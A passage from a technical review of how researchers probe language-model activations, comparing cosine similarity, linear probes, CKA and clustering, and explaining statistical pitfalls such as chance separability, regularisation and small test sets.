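A calculation for the difference of means suggests why the benefit fades. If each coordinate has variance σ² within a category, the average of n examples has error variance σ²/n. With five positives and five negatives, the difference between the two averages has error variance σ²/5 + σ²/5 = 0.4σ². With five positives and 1,750 negatives, it is about 0.2σ², the same as with ten of each. Even unlimited negatives therefore reduce the error no more than doubling a balanced sample would, and doubling helps less when the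 sample is already large.

These gains are averages over several probes, so they can't be used to rank cosine similarity against the trained probes. The probe types differed most clearly when Tyagi and Heimersheim used a language model to write additional spam. For the five best probes, doubling the positives with synthetic emails raised AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. With 10 or 20 times as many positives, the sparse-autoencoder probes kept improving and the linear probes' gains tapered off, but the cosine probes became much worse. At a factor of 20, three real emails come with 57 synthetic ones, so a₊ mostly reflects the generator's style. Attention probes had a lower AUROC when negatives far outnumbered positives, but often reached high recall with balanced training data.

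The tasks were favourable to all the probes. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails the model classified correctly and questions it could answer correctly without pressure. They also describe spam as a relatively simple concept for current models. A few examples may be enough to probe for a category the model already recognises, but these results don't show that they are enough for an unfamiliar one.

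### Where the gap is large and where it is small

The dialogue experiments by Sun and colleagues allow a more direct comparison, because both methods were used to identify the same 30 characters from the same activations. The scores below are AUROC averaged over the characters, so chance is 0.5.

| Method | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine neighbours, all dimensions | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
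| Cosine neighbours, 10 dimensions taken from the probe | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |

The probe reached 0.733 on the Qwen model, though a researcher who had used only cosine neighbours might have concluded that the model hardly represents the characters. With shuffled labels, the probe fell to exactly 0.500 in all three models.

For the middle row, Sun and colleagues took the probe's weight vectors for the 30 characters, found the ten directions that best summarise them, and discarded everything else in the activations. Applying the same cosine formula to what remained closed about 60 to 70% of the gap. This supports the explanation that irrelevant dimensions dilute cosine similarity. However, the result doesn't show that cosine similarity works as an independent method, because the labels determined which ten dimensions to keep.

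The gap is much smaller when the comparison uses a single direction from the start. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports 102 comparisons between a difference-of-means direction and logistic regression, with 400 training examples in 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions. On held-out examples, the difference of means achieved roughly 97% of logistic regression's AUROC. The difference of means also needs labels, although the study calls it unsupervised.

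The difference of means failed badly in a few cases, which the overall figure does not show. Linear discriminant analysis, which performed almost the same as logistic regression, beat it by only 0.002 in the 54 easy comparisons but by 0.117 in the 22 hard ones. For some concepts, the difference of means scored lower than usual while logistic regression did as well as usual or better, so the information was linearly decodable even though the difference between the averages did not point in the right direction.

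### Decodable prompts and unchanged geometry

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) applied a probe and a geometric comparison to system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. They wrote 20 prompts in five categories: minimal instructions, personas, safety rules, output formats and subject domains. Each of 17 models then processed 100 questions under every prompt.

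In the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, a logistic regression predicted a system prompt's category from the activation with the prompt minus the activation without it. Accuracy averaged 97.8% and was above 85% at every layer, compared with 21% by chance. Similarity between the activations with and without the prompt, measured geometrically by centred kernel alignment (CKA), was 0.88 to 1.0, where 1 is the maximum.

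CKA compares two sets of activations for the same inputs. Let X be a matrix with one row per input (here, one per token) and one column per coordinate, and let Y hold the activations of the same inputs under the other condition. After centring every column,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent recipe starts with a table of dot products between every two rows of X, K_X = XXᵀ, and a similar table for Y, K_Y = YYᵀ. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, each treated as one long vector. It is high when inputs that are close together in one set are also close together in the other. Rotating all the activations or multiplying them by a constant doesn't change it.

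Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode every prompt category but "restructure" their computation only for some. They count a layer as changed if its CKA falls below 0.95. On average, persona prompts changed 50.3% of layers and safety prompts only 7.3%, from which they infer that models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them. (They place the threshold about 300 standard deviations below the CKA for identical prompts. By their own figures, a mean of 0.997 and a standard deviation of 0.003, it is about 16.)

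The centring step suggests another possible explanation. Suppose a prompt adds the same vector v to the activation of every token. Centring removes v, so the two matrices become identical and CKA is 1, however long v is. But the probe's input is the difference between the two activations, which is v, so a probe can still identify the prompt perfectly. A uniform shift could also change the model's behaviour considerably, so a high CKA doesn't show that the instruction has no effect on that behaviour.

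Other kinds of small changes also have little effect on CKA. Usama and Chang prove that the first-order effects of a perturbation cancel in the CKA formula, leaving an effect proportional to the square of the perturbation's size. Halving a small perturbation therefore cuts the drop in CKA to about a quarter.

Ordinary cosine similarity between the flattened activation matrices was almost uncorrelated with CKA (0.03). Unlike CKA, cosine similarity without centring responds to a uniform shift, which may explain part of the disagreement. So two geometric analyses of the same activations can lead to different conclusions, even without a probe.

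Usama and Chang offer evidence that CKA identifies layers that matter for behaviour. They replaced the activations in the five most changed layers with those from a run without the prompt, then did the same for the five least changed layers. Replacing activations in the most changed layers affected the output more in 16 of 17 models. But the test used ten coding questions and measured how much of the output looked like code. It supports using CKA to find where formatting instructions act, but does not show whether safety instructions act through shifts that CKA misses.

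The probe result has a weakness too. Usama and Chang used five-fold cross-validation on 1,900 samples, 100 for each of 19 prompts, and mention no grouping by prompt. If they split the samples without regard to prompt, nearly every test prompt also appeared in the training data with other questions, and the probe only had to recognise the 19 prompts. In thousands of dimensions, a linear classifier can usually sort 19 distinct points into any five groups, even random ones. The 97.8% is good evidence that activations reveal which prompt the model received, but finding out whether prompts in the same category have anything in common would require testing the probe on prompts it had never seen.

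### CKA as an average over readouts

The proof in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* shows exactly what a high CKA implies about linear decoding. It starts from a target z, which assigns a number to each of M inputs, such as +1 for members of a category and −1 for the rest. The best weights w for reading the target from X are those that maximise

(1/M) z·(Xw) − (b/2) ‖w‖²

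The first term rewards agreement with the target, and the second penalises large weights, with b setting the strength of the penalty. The solution is

w = Xᵀz / (bM)

and the resulting predictions are K_X z / (bM). The predictions from Y have the same form. Their agreement is the dot product of the two sets of predictions, which is zᵀK_X K_Y z up to a constant.

If we average this agreement over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have variance one, the result is proportional to the sum of the products of matching entries in K_X and K_Y. Normalizing it as in cosine similarity, using the corresponding quantities for X with itself and Y with itself, gives exactly CKA.

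For a category that contains half of the inputs, Xᵀz is the sum of the members' activations minus the sum of the others', so w, the best readout under the penalty on weights, points along the difference between the two groups' means. CKA therefore averages over readouts that don't adjust for the noise within categories. Replacing the penalty on weights with one on the variance of the predictions turns the average into canonical correlation analysis, an older measure that compares whitened activations. Combining the two penalties gives measures between CKA and canonical correlation analysis.

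An average over all targets can be high even if one target has become unreadable. Let a and c be perpendicular vectors of length one, with one entry per input. Suppose a follows the topic of each text and c follows its category, and that

K_X = 100 aaᵀ + ccᵀ

K_Y = 100 aaᵀ

In X, the standard deviation of topic is ten times that of category, and Y contains no category information. CKA between X and Y is 10,000 / (√10,001 × 100), or 0.99995, because CKA weights each direction in proportion to the square of its variance, so topic counts ten thousand times as much as category. But the agreement for the target c is zero, because a probe can read the category from X but not from Y.

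A researcher interested in one category can avoid this by computing zᵀK_X K_Y z for that category's labels. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* also shows that the highest and lowest agreement across targets are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X), with each table scaled by the chosen penalty. Reporting the lowest agreement alongside the average would show whether any readout had changed.

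The mismatch is greater for the system prompts because the targets in this theory vary from token to token within a prompt condition, while the prompt category stays the same. The category therefore isn't one of the targets that CKA averages over.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves more generally that if two representations contain exactly the same information about the input, they are equally informative about every category that depends only on the input. The reverse doesn't hold, because two representations can preserve the same category while discarding different irrelevant details. The guarantee requires exact equality, so it doesn't cover a CKA of 0.99.

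### Visible clusters and separable topics

Many papers plot clusters as their geometric analysis. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, combined such plots with probes for text genre. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct write texts, which GPT-4 Turbo divided into passages and labelled as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code. People then removed mislabelled passages. For comparison, they used CORE, a corpus of web texts, and merged its many genres into eight, such as news report, opinion and personal blog.

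| Dataset | Genres | Clusters in the plot | Best probe, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 5 | Partly match the genres | 0.98 |
| CORE | 8 | Overlap heavily | 0.71 |

F1 combines precision, the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of actual positives that the probe finds. Macro F1 gives every genre equal weight. The probes were trained on Mistral-7B activations averaged over each passage. On CORE, the probes distinguished genres that were almost indistinguishable in the plot, and they scored higher than probes trained on activations from a copy of the model with random weights.

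The plots and the probes used different vectors. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues made the plots from the output of a separate text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which they compressed to two dimensions with the PHATE algorithm. The overlap on CORE might come from the encoder, the compression or the genres themselves. Still, the genres that were harder to tell apart in the plots were also harder for the probes to decode. The two datasets also differ in that CORE has more genres and the mislabelled synthetic passages had already been removed.

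Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, used one set of vectors, the last-token activations of 11 models for abstracts from six scientific fields, with up to 20,000 abstracts per field. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they fitted a support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximizes the gap between two groups. They counted a pair as separable if the classifier made no errors.

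| Model | Dimensions | Separable pairs at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 5,120 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4,096 | 15 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 2,304 | 13 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 8 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 5 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0 |

Saglam and colleagues describe no held-out test set, so these results apply to the abstracts used for fitting. The results are still informative because a linear classifier could not separate random labels in this data, where every pair of fields has more than 31,000 abstracts and no model has more than 5,120 dimensions. With only a few dozen abstracts it could, and the results would be worthless. The researchers excluded economics and quantitative finance because these fields had fewer abstracts than some models have dimensions. More dimensions still make separation easier, so the smaller models' results may partly reflect their lower number of dimensions and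 not how well they represent the fields.

Computer science and electrical engineering were the pair that most often could not be separated. Mistral-24B and Llama 3.1-8B separated them, but not after Saglam and colleagues masked the rarest 10% of words. The other pairs remained highly separable until the masking reached 50 to 60%. The difference between most fields is therefore spread across a text, while the difference between computer science and electrical engineering depends on a few technical terms. The smallest GPT-2 model's average score of about 97% would not show this.

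Saglam and colleagues also found that fewer than 10% of the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by variance, often accounted for nearly all the variance in the activations for a field's abstracts. Among physics abstracts, some low-variance components seemed to reflect finer distinctions, such as the one between condensed-matter and particle physics. Cosine similarity would give those components almost no weight, but a probe could use them.

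### What geometry adds

Accuracy stops being informative once a probe makes no errors. In the worked example from the previous section, moving the two categories ten times farther apart would only raise the probe's accuracy from 99.997% to practically 100%. Accuracy also doesn't measure how large the difference between the categories is compared with everything else in the activations.

Similarities between activations do reflect this prominence. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) uses a cosine-based separability ratio that is near 1 when two groups of texts are not separated. In both models tested, computer-science texts and Shakespeare had a ratio above 1.4, while the closest of the three pairs had a ratio of about 1. The study also compares how the values of each coordinate are distributed. Hate speech and other speech were more alike by this measure than information security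 and the theory of computation, so a distinction that matters a great deal to people can account for very little of a model's activity.

Geometry can also reveal an order among categories. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) examines prompts labelled with the levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental tasks from remembering facts to creating something new. Probes could decode the levels from early layers onwards. The category averages showed that adjacent levels separate progressively, which suggests that the levels form a scale rather than a set of unrelated labels. The probe's errors followed the same order, so a probe can also reveal an order if it makes errors. According to the paper, the model may be grouping prompts by task type or surface strategy, so the order doesn't prove that the model represents complexity itself.

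Clustering can test whether a set of labels is finer than the distinct groups in the activations. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) uses texts that are each labeled under three schemes, with 28, 7 and 4 emotion categories. It measures how well clusters match each scheme, corrected for chance, and how many clusters are needed to reach 95% of the best match.

| Labelling scheme | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
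|---|---|---|---|
| 28 categories | 17 | 13 | 15 |
| 7 categories | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 categories | 2 | 3 | 4 |

For the finest scheme, which has 28 emotion labels, no number of clusters does much better than 13 to 17. This suggests that the most prominent groups combine several emotions. A probe trained on all 28 labels would instead use any difference that separates each emotion from the others, however small.

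### The most prominent split may be the wrong one

An analysis that finds groups without labels has no information about which grouping the researcher had in mind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues demonstrated this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), using the words "banana" and "shed" to test contrast-consistent search (CCS), then a leading method for finding out what a model knows without labelled answers.

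CCS starts with contrast pairs. A film review, for instance, appears once with the claim that it is positive (x⁺) and once with the claim that it is negative (x⁻). To remove the obvious difference between the two claims, the method centres and rescales the activations for each claim separately. It then trains a linear probe to give probabilities p that minimise

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

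The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for opposite claims. The second is small when the probe is confident. The hope was that few features other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that for any yes-or-no property of the review, some probe makes both terms of the loss zero. The probe outputs p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 if the review has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The proof doesn't show that this probe is linear or that training will find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

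Researchers gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, prompts containing film reviews from IMDb. They appended "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Besides contrast-consistent search (CCS), they tested two standard unsupervised methods. One split the reviews along the first principal component of the differences between paired activations, and the other used k-means, a clustering algorithm, with two clusters. With normal prompts, all three methods recovered the reviews' sentiment well. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. The principal component and k-means separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts instead. So did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

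This result is puzzling at first, because both halves of a pair end in the same word. If the word simply added a vector to the activation, that vector would cancel when one half is subtracted from the other. A small model of the activations shows how the word can survive. Let s be +1 or −1 for the claim "positive" or "negative", r the same for the review's actual sentiment, and b the same for "banana" or "shed". Suppose that

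activation = sA + rR + bB + srC + sbD

where A, R, B, C and D are fixed vectors. Centring each claim's activations separately removes sA. Subtracting x⁻ from x⁺ then cancels rR and bB, which leaves

difference = 2rC + 2bD

D preserves information about the word because it encodes the exclusive-or of the word and the claim. C likewise preserves information about sentiment, since it encodes whether the claim matches the review. If C and D are perpendicular and nothing else varies, the first principal component follows the longer vector. In this experiment, D was apparently longer. A plot of the first three components shows the reviews grouped by word and, less prominently, by sentiment, so sentiment was still present.

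Texts in real datasets don't end in random nouns, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural distraction. They added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice to each review, and the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In an instruction-tuned model, the effect was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's general attitude but not her opinion of each text. Almost half of the CCS probes then learned to predict Alice's view on the texts to which that attitude applied.

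*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes fixing this by averaging the two activations in each contrast pair, clustering these averages, and then centring and rescaling the activations within each cluster. In the model above, the average of a pair is rR + bB. If the averages cluster by word, b is constant within a cluster, so centring removes 2bD and leaves only 2rC, the sentiment. If B is shorter than R, however, they may cluster by sentiment, and centring then removes the sentiment and keeps the word. The method works when the distraction is the most prominent feature of the averages.

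More realistic tests have not produced a dependable solution. In *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues added distracting features to solutions of school maths problems and tested several methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy fell considerably when the distracting feature was agreement with the user's opinion, but changed little when it was the tense of a sentence. They also tested political statements whose factual accuracy was unrelated to their political leaning. Most methods separated these statements by leaning, even though the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Combining several principal components avoided this error but failed on a similar test with toxic comments.

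Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions, and some unsupervised methods learned to tell maths from politics. Similarly, if examples of two types of reasoning came from different textbooks, their activations might form two clean clusters that match the labels almost perfectly but reflect the textbooks rather than the reasoning. A supervised probe would not expose this error, because it could also score highly by using the difference between the textbooks.

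## How can a probe succeed on a small dataset when there is nothing to find?

A linear probe can classify its training examples perfectly even when the labels come from coin tosses. Suppose a dataset has 64 texts and each activation h has 2,048 coordinates. A perfect fit requires the score w·h + b to have the right sign for every text. The probe can adjust 2,048 weights (w) and a constant (b) to meet these 64 conditions. It can usually even give every text an exact score, such as +1 for one label and −1 for the other. A training accuracy of 100% is therefore no evidence that the model encodes the category.

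### Cover's counting theorem

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a formula for the number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate. For N points in d dimensions and a probe with a constant term, the number is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In total, N points have 2^N possible labellings. The formula requires the points to be in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points in a plane lying on one line.

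Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. If a boundary that separates a labelling of the existing points can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, so the old labelling produces two separable labellings. Otherwise it produces only one. Requiring a boundary to pass through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings that produce two is the number of separable labellings of the existing points in one fewer dimension. Applying this rule repeatedly gives the formula for boundaries through the origin. A constant term acts as one extra dimension, as Reed and Marks (1999) explain in *Neural Smithing*, which gives the version above.

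*Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (Cover and Efron, 1967) traces the count of possible labellings to Ludwig Schläfli, who worked out in the 19th century how many regions a set of planes through the origin cuts space into. Each activation defines one such plane, which separates the weight vectors that give it a positive score from those that give it a negative one. Each region of weight vectors therefore corresponds to one labelling.

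For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two are exclusive-or and its negation, which no linear probe can learn.

When N is at most d + 1, the sum includes every term and comes to 2^N, so a probe can separate any labelling. In 2,048 dimensions this holds for 64 texts, and for any number up to 2,049. Above that limit, a probe can still separate 99.9% of all labellings of 3,900 points, half of those of 4,098 points, and about 0.1% of those of 4,300. The share is always half at 2(d + 1) points. Reed and Marks warn that below roughly this number a probe may generalise poorly, because it will probably separate the training points even if the rule behind the labels isn't linear.

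Real activations are not always in general position. For example, if the last token of every text is a full stop, the initial vectors at that position can be identical, and no probe can separate identical vectors. But separability is common deeper in the network. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the training sets of six datasets at 28 layers each and found a boundary without errors in 152 of the 168 cases. On HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, it found one at 26 of 28 layers. Yet no probing method it compared exceeded 79% accuracy on unseen HateXplain examples in any of six models.

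Compressing the activations first makes a perfect fit more informative. If a researcher reduces each of the 64 activations to 10 dimensions without using the labels, a probe can perfectly separate only about one in 60 million random labellings. Picking the 10 dimensions that best distinguish the categories removes this protection against chance fits, because the choice itself can fit the labels.

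### What a probe learns from 20 examples

Accuracy on new examples depends on how well the probe has estimated the category's direction. In the earlier two-category example, activations have 6,400 dimensions, the category averages are 100u + e and 100u − e, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 in every dimension. A probe that knows e is 99.997% accurate. A researcher who has n examples of each category can estimate e by taking half the difference between the two sample averages:

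g = e + error

Each coordinate of the error has a variance of 0.25²/(2n), so the expected squared length of the error is

6,400 × 0.25² / (2n) = 200/n

In so many dimensions, the error is almost perpendicular to e. The squared length of g is then about 1 + 200/n, and its cosine similarity with the true direction is

cos(g, e) ≈ 1 / √(1 + 200/n)

When g is scaled to length one, the average scores of the two categories are cos(g, e) and −cos(g, e), and the noise in a score still has a standard deviation of 0.25. The shared vector 100u adds the same amount to every score, so a boundary midway between the categories cancels it. Accuracy on new examples is therefore Φ(cos(g, e) / 0.25).

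| Examples per category | Squared length of error | Cosine with true direction | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 0.16 | 73% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.30 | 89% |
| 50 | 4 | 0.45 | 96% |
| 200 | 1 | 0.71 | 99.8% |

With 20 examples per category, the probe classifies 89% of new examples correctly even though ten elevenths of the squared length of g is error. Its high accuracy therefore doesn't show that it has found the model's direction for the category. The probe's mistakes come almost entirely from the shortage of training data, so they aren't evidence that the model encodes the category unreliably.

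Each example's score is g·h, measured from the midpoint between the two sample averages. The expected score is 1 for a new example from the first category but 11 for a training example from that category, because the training example's own noise is part of the average from which the researcher computed g. That noise has a squared length of about 400 and enters g with a weight of 1/(2 × 20), which adds 10 to the score. The scores have a standard deviation of about 0.25 × √11 = 0.83, so training examples lie on average 13 standard deviations from the boundary and new examples only 1.2.

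Now suppose there is nothing to find, so e is zero. A training example's expected score falls only from 11 to 10, with a standard deviation of 0.79. The training examples are still about 13 standard deviations from the boundary, but the probe's accuracy on new examples is 50%. Even a large gap between the categories in the training data can therefore be entirely noise.

### Ridge regularisation

Logistic regression has another problem when a boundary separates the training examples perfectly. With labels y of +1 and −1, it minimises the average of

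log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b)))

If a boundary classifies every example correctly, y(w·h + b) is positive for all of them. Doubling w and b leaves the boundary where it is but doubles these values, which lowers the loss. Each further doubling brings the loss closer to zero, but it never reaches zero, so no best solution exists and the weights grow without limit. The final weights therefore depend on when the software stops.

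Two examples in one dimension show the effect. Place a positive example at +1 and a negative one at −1, and set b to zero. The loss is 0.31 at w = 1, 0.007 at w = 5 and 0.00005 at w = 10. Ridge regularisation adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights:

(λ/2) ‖w‖²

With λ = 0.1 the total is smallest at w ≈ 1.6, and with λ = 0.01 at w ≈ 3.4. Any positive λ gives a finite solution.

In thousands of dimensions, λ also changes the direction of w. When the categories are equally large, a very strong penalty makes w point along the difference of means. As the penalty approaches zero, w becomes perpendicular to the boundary that separates the two categories with the widest gap. The position of this boundary depends on the few training examples closest to it. The choice of λ therefore affects how much w reflects the average of all examples and how much it fits the difficult ones.

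Gao and colleagues tested how much this choice matters. In their method, RAPTOR, they standardise each coordinate using only the training examples, try 100 values of λ, and keep the one with the highest accuracy on a separate validation set. If several values tie, they keep the one with the strongest penalty. They then refit the probe on the training and validation examples together and measure its test accuracy on a third set that played no part in these choices.

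The comparison covered six instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and six two-category datasets on topics including sentiment, sarcasm, hate speech and factual truth. Gao and colleagues repeated it with five splits, using about 64% of the data for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. The table shows the average test accuracy over the 36 combinations of model and dataset, using the layer with the highest validation accuracy.

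| Method | Best layer | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 86.6% | 81.9% |
| xRFM, a more complex nonlinear method | 86.4% | 81.9% |
| Logistic regression with fixed λ | 83.6% | 78.3% |
| Difference of means | 82.7% | 74.7% |

The fixed penalty was λ = 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. This is the default in the widely used scikit-learn library. Tuning the penalty raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points at the best layer and made an ordinary linear probe as accurate as a much more elaborate method. The gain varied by dataset, and on Cities, which contains true and false statements about cities, the probe was about 99% accurate with either penalty. On HateXplain with Llama-3.1-8B, tuning raised best-layer accuracy from 69.8% to 77.0%.

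On the Common dataset, logistic regression with the default penalty did worse than the difference of means at the best layer in all six models. The difference of means is less flexible, so it is less able to fit chance patterns in the sample. If it beats a trained probe, a researcher should suspect that the penalty is too weak before concluding anything about the model.

### Stable directions

Gao and colleagues also measured how much a probe's direction changes with the sample. They removed a random 20% of the training and validation examples, refitted the probe, and repeated this 20 times. The stability score is the average cosine similarity between the resulting directions, ignoring signs. They computed it for 18 combinations of model and dataset.

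Averaged over layers, RAPTOR had a median stability of 0.90, compared with 0.81 for the fixed penalty. The difference of means and GCS, which also relies on averaging, were more stable than RAPTOR. At each method's most stable layer, the differences disappeared, and the median rounded to 1.00 for RAPTOR and both averaging methods. The difference of means was the least accurate method in the table above, but averaged over layers, its direction depended less on the sample than RAPTOR's did.

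These scores can be high even without a real category, because the repeated samples overlap. Two random selections of 80% of a dataset share about 80% of their examples, and therefore much of their noise. In the two-category example with e set to zero, where there is nothing to find, the difference-of-means directions from two such selections would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.8. With the real category and 20 examples of each kind, it would be 0.81. The score is useful for comparing methods on the same data, but a value of 0.8 is not evidence that a category exists.

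Independent samples are more revealing. For two probes trained on separate data, Gao and colleagues derive the approximation

cosine similarity ≈ α² / (α² + σ²)

where α is the length of the learned weights along the true direction and σ is the length of the rest. In the example with 20 examples per category, α² is 1 and σ² is 10, so two independent probes have a similarity of only 0.09, even though each is 89% accurate. With 200 per category the similarity is 0.5.

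The same theory, which assumes normally distributed data, predicts that accuracy depends on the ratio of examples to dimensions. The same is true in the two-category example, where the squared length of the error is proportional to dimensions divided by examples. Gao and colleagues tested the prediction by training probes on samples of different sizes from real activations. Across 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, the median rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.86. They report the correlation for the best value of λ, which somewhat overstates how well the theory fits, but the trend is clear.

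### How little 16 test examples can show

A held-out test set removes the bias of training accuracy, but it introduces a problem of its own if it is small. If a researcher with 64 texts keeps a quarter of them for testing, the test set has 16. Suppose the probe classifies all 16 correctly. A probe with a true accuracy of p would do this with probability p^16, and p^16 falls to 2.5% at

p = 0.025^(1/16) ≈ 0.79

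The exact 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 79% to 100%. Lower scores leave even more room:

| Correct out of 16 | Observed accuracy | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 79–100% |
| 14 | 88% | 62–98% |
| 12 | 75% | 48–93% |

On a small test set, a probe can get three quarters of the examples right by chance. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 12 out of 16 right about 4% of the time.

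The intervals describe one trained probe. They don't include the variation that would come from training on a different sample, and they assume that the test examples are independent. Sixteen questions written from two templates may provide little more information than two questions.

Cross-validation gives a prediction for all 64 texts instead of 16, but this isn't as good as having 64 separate test examples. In five-fold cross-validation, any two of the five probes share three quarters of their training data, so an unusual text can affect the predictions for many others. An interval that treats the 64 results as independent will usually be too narrow.

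### Reporting the best of many layers

Small test sets are especially misleading when a researcher tests many layers and reports the best one. Suppose a category has no linear signal at any of 32 layers and the test set has 16 examples. The chance of 12 or more correct answers at a given layer is 3.8%. If the layers gave independent results, the chance that at least one of them reached this score would be

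1 − (1 − 0.038)^32 ≈ 71%

If the results from 32 layers were independent, the chance of at least one layer getting 13 or more correct answers by luck would be about 29%. In practice, each layer adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations and their results aren't independent. The true risk is between the figures for one layer and for 32 independent layers. It grows if the researcher also tries several token positions, pooling methods and values of λ.

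The remedy is to choose the layer using data that are not used for the final score. Gao and colleagues chose it by validation accuracy, and Sadeghi and Becker avoided the problem by fixing the layer in advance. A separate validation set keeps the test score fair, but the choice of layer is still unreliable when there are few examples. A validation set made up of 16% of 64 texts has about ten texts, so validation accuracy can take only 11 values and many layers will tie. Nested cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset by repeating the choice of layer inside every training fold.

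*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) gives an example of an unreliable choice of layer. Its linear probe, trained on reasoning problems, uses one of 32 layers. When the researchers chose the layer by accuracy on held-out problems from the probe's own training dataset, they got a layer in the same middle part of the network for every dataset. When they used a single set of factual questions instead, the choice moved to layers 9 to 13. The probes were only 28 to 46% accurate on those questions, so the results gave little basis for choosing one layer over another.

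Looking for a single best layer may also be a mistake. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) argues that concepts emerge gradually over a continuous range of layers, so the layer with the widest separation shows only one point in the process. If so, a real category should be decodable at several neighbouring layers, and an isolated peak is suspicious. But a broad peak doesn't prove that the category is real, because neighbouring layers share much of their noise.

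### A study with 13 prompts per category

These limits affect published comparisons such as Bouwens's *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper on where in a network different kinds of task become linearly decodable. The dataset has 215 prompts in 16 categories, or about 13 per category. Bouwens trained 128 probes on the residual-stream activations of four instruction-tuned models, including Mistral-7B and an eight-billion-parameter Llama. Some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became decodable in earlier layers than others. The models also differed in their late layers, where probe accuracy dropped in Mistral-7B.

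With 13 prompts, a perfect score for one category is compatible with a true accuracy of about 75%. If the true accuracy is 80%, the observed score has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so two equally decodable categories can easily score 15 points apart, enough to change their order in a ranking.

Bouwens tested whether the results depended on the preprocessing. The main analysis standardises the activations. With raw activations, the rank correlation with the original ordering was 0.287, and after scaling each activation to length one it was 0.101. With 16 categories, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the detailed ordering almost completely disappeared.

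Statistical power, the probability of detecting a real effect, was similarly limited when Bouwens compared the rankings of two models. With 16 categories, the comparison had 80% power only for correlations of about 0.65 or more, so it could easily have missed a weaker one. More prompts would make each category's score more precise, but the number of categories would still limit the comparison.

Bouwens therefore reports only whether a category becomes decodable in the early, middle or late part of a network, and makes no claim about exact rankings. A separate analysis with sparse autoencoders found features that respond selectively to some categories. This supports the broad pattern, but the analysis used the same models, and the autoencoders would also respond to any difference in wording between the categories. The sensitivity to preprocessing is probably the most useful result for other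 researchers, because many studies of this size report a detailed ordering from a single pipeline.

### Accuracy below chance

When there is nothing to find, a probe should be right half the time on two equally common categories. On small datasets it can do consistently worse, because the training and test sets come from the same small set of examples.

The simplest case is leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests each example with a probe trained on all the others. With 20 examples of each category, a classifier that always predicts the more common category in its training data has an accuracy of 0%. When the test example comes from category A, the training data contain 19 examples of A and 20 of B, so the classifier predicts B. For the same reason, it predicts A when the test example comes from B.

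A probe that uses the activations can have a milder form of the same problem. In the two-category example with e set to zero, suppose the probe assigns each test example to the category with the nearer average. The average of 19 examples is slightly noisier than the average of 20, so it tends to be farther from any new example. The probe therefore chooses the other category more often, and its expected accuracy is about 37%. Holding out equal numbers of both categories in every fold removes this effect.

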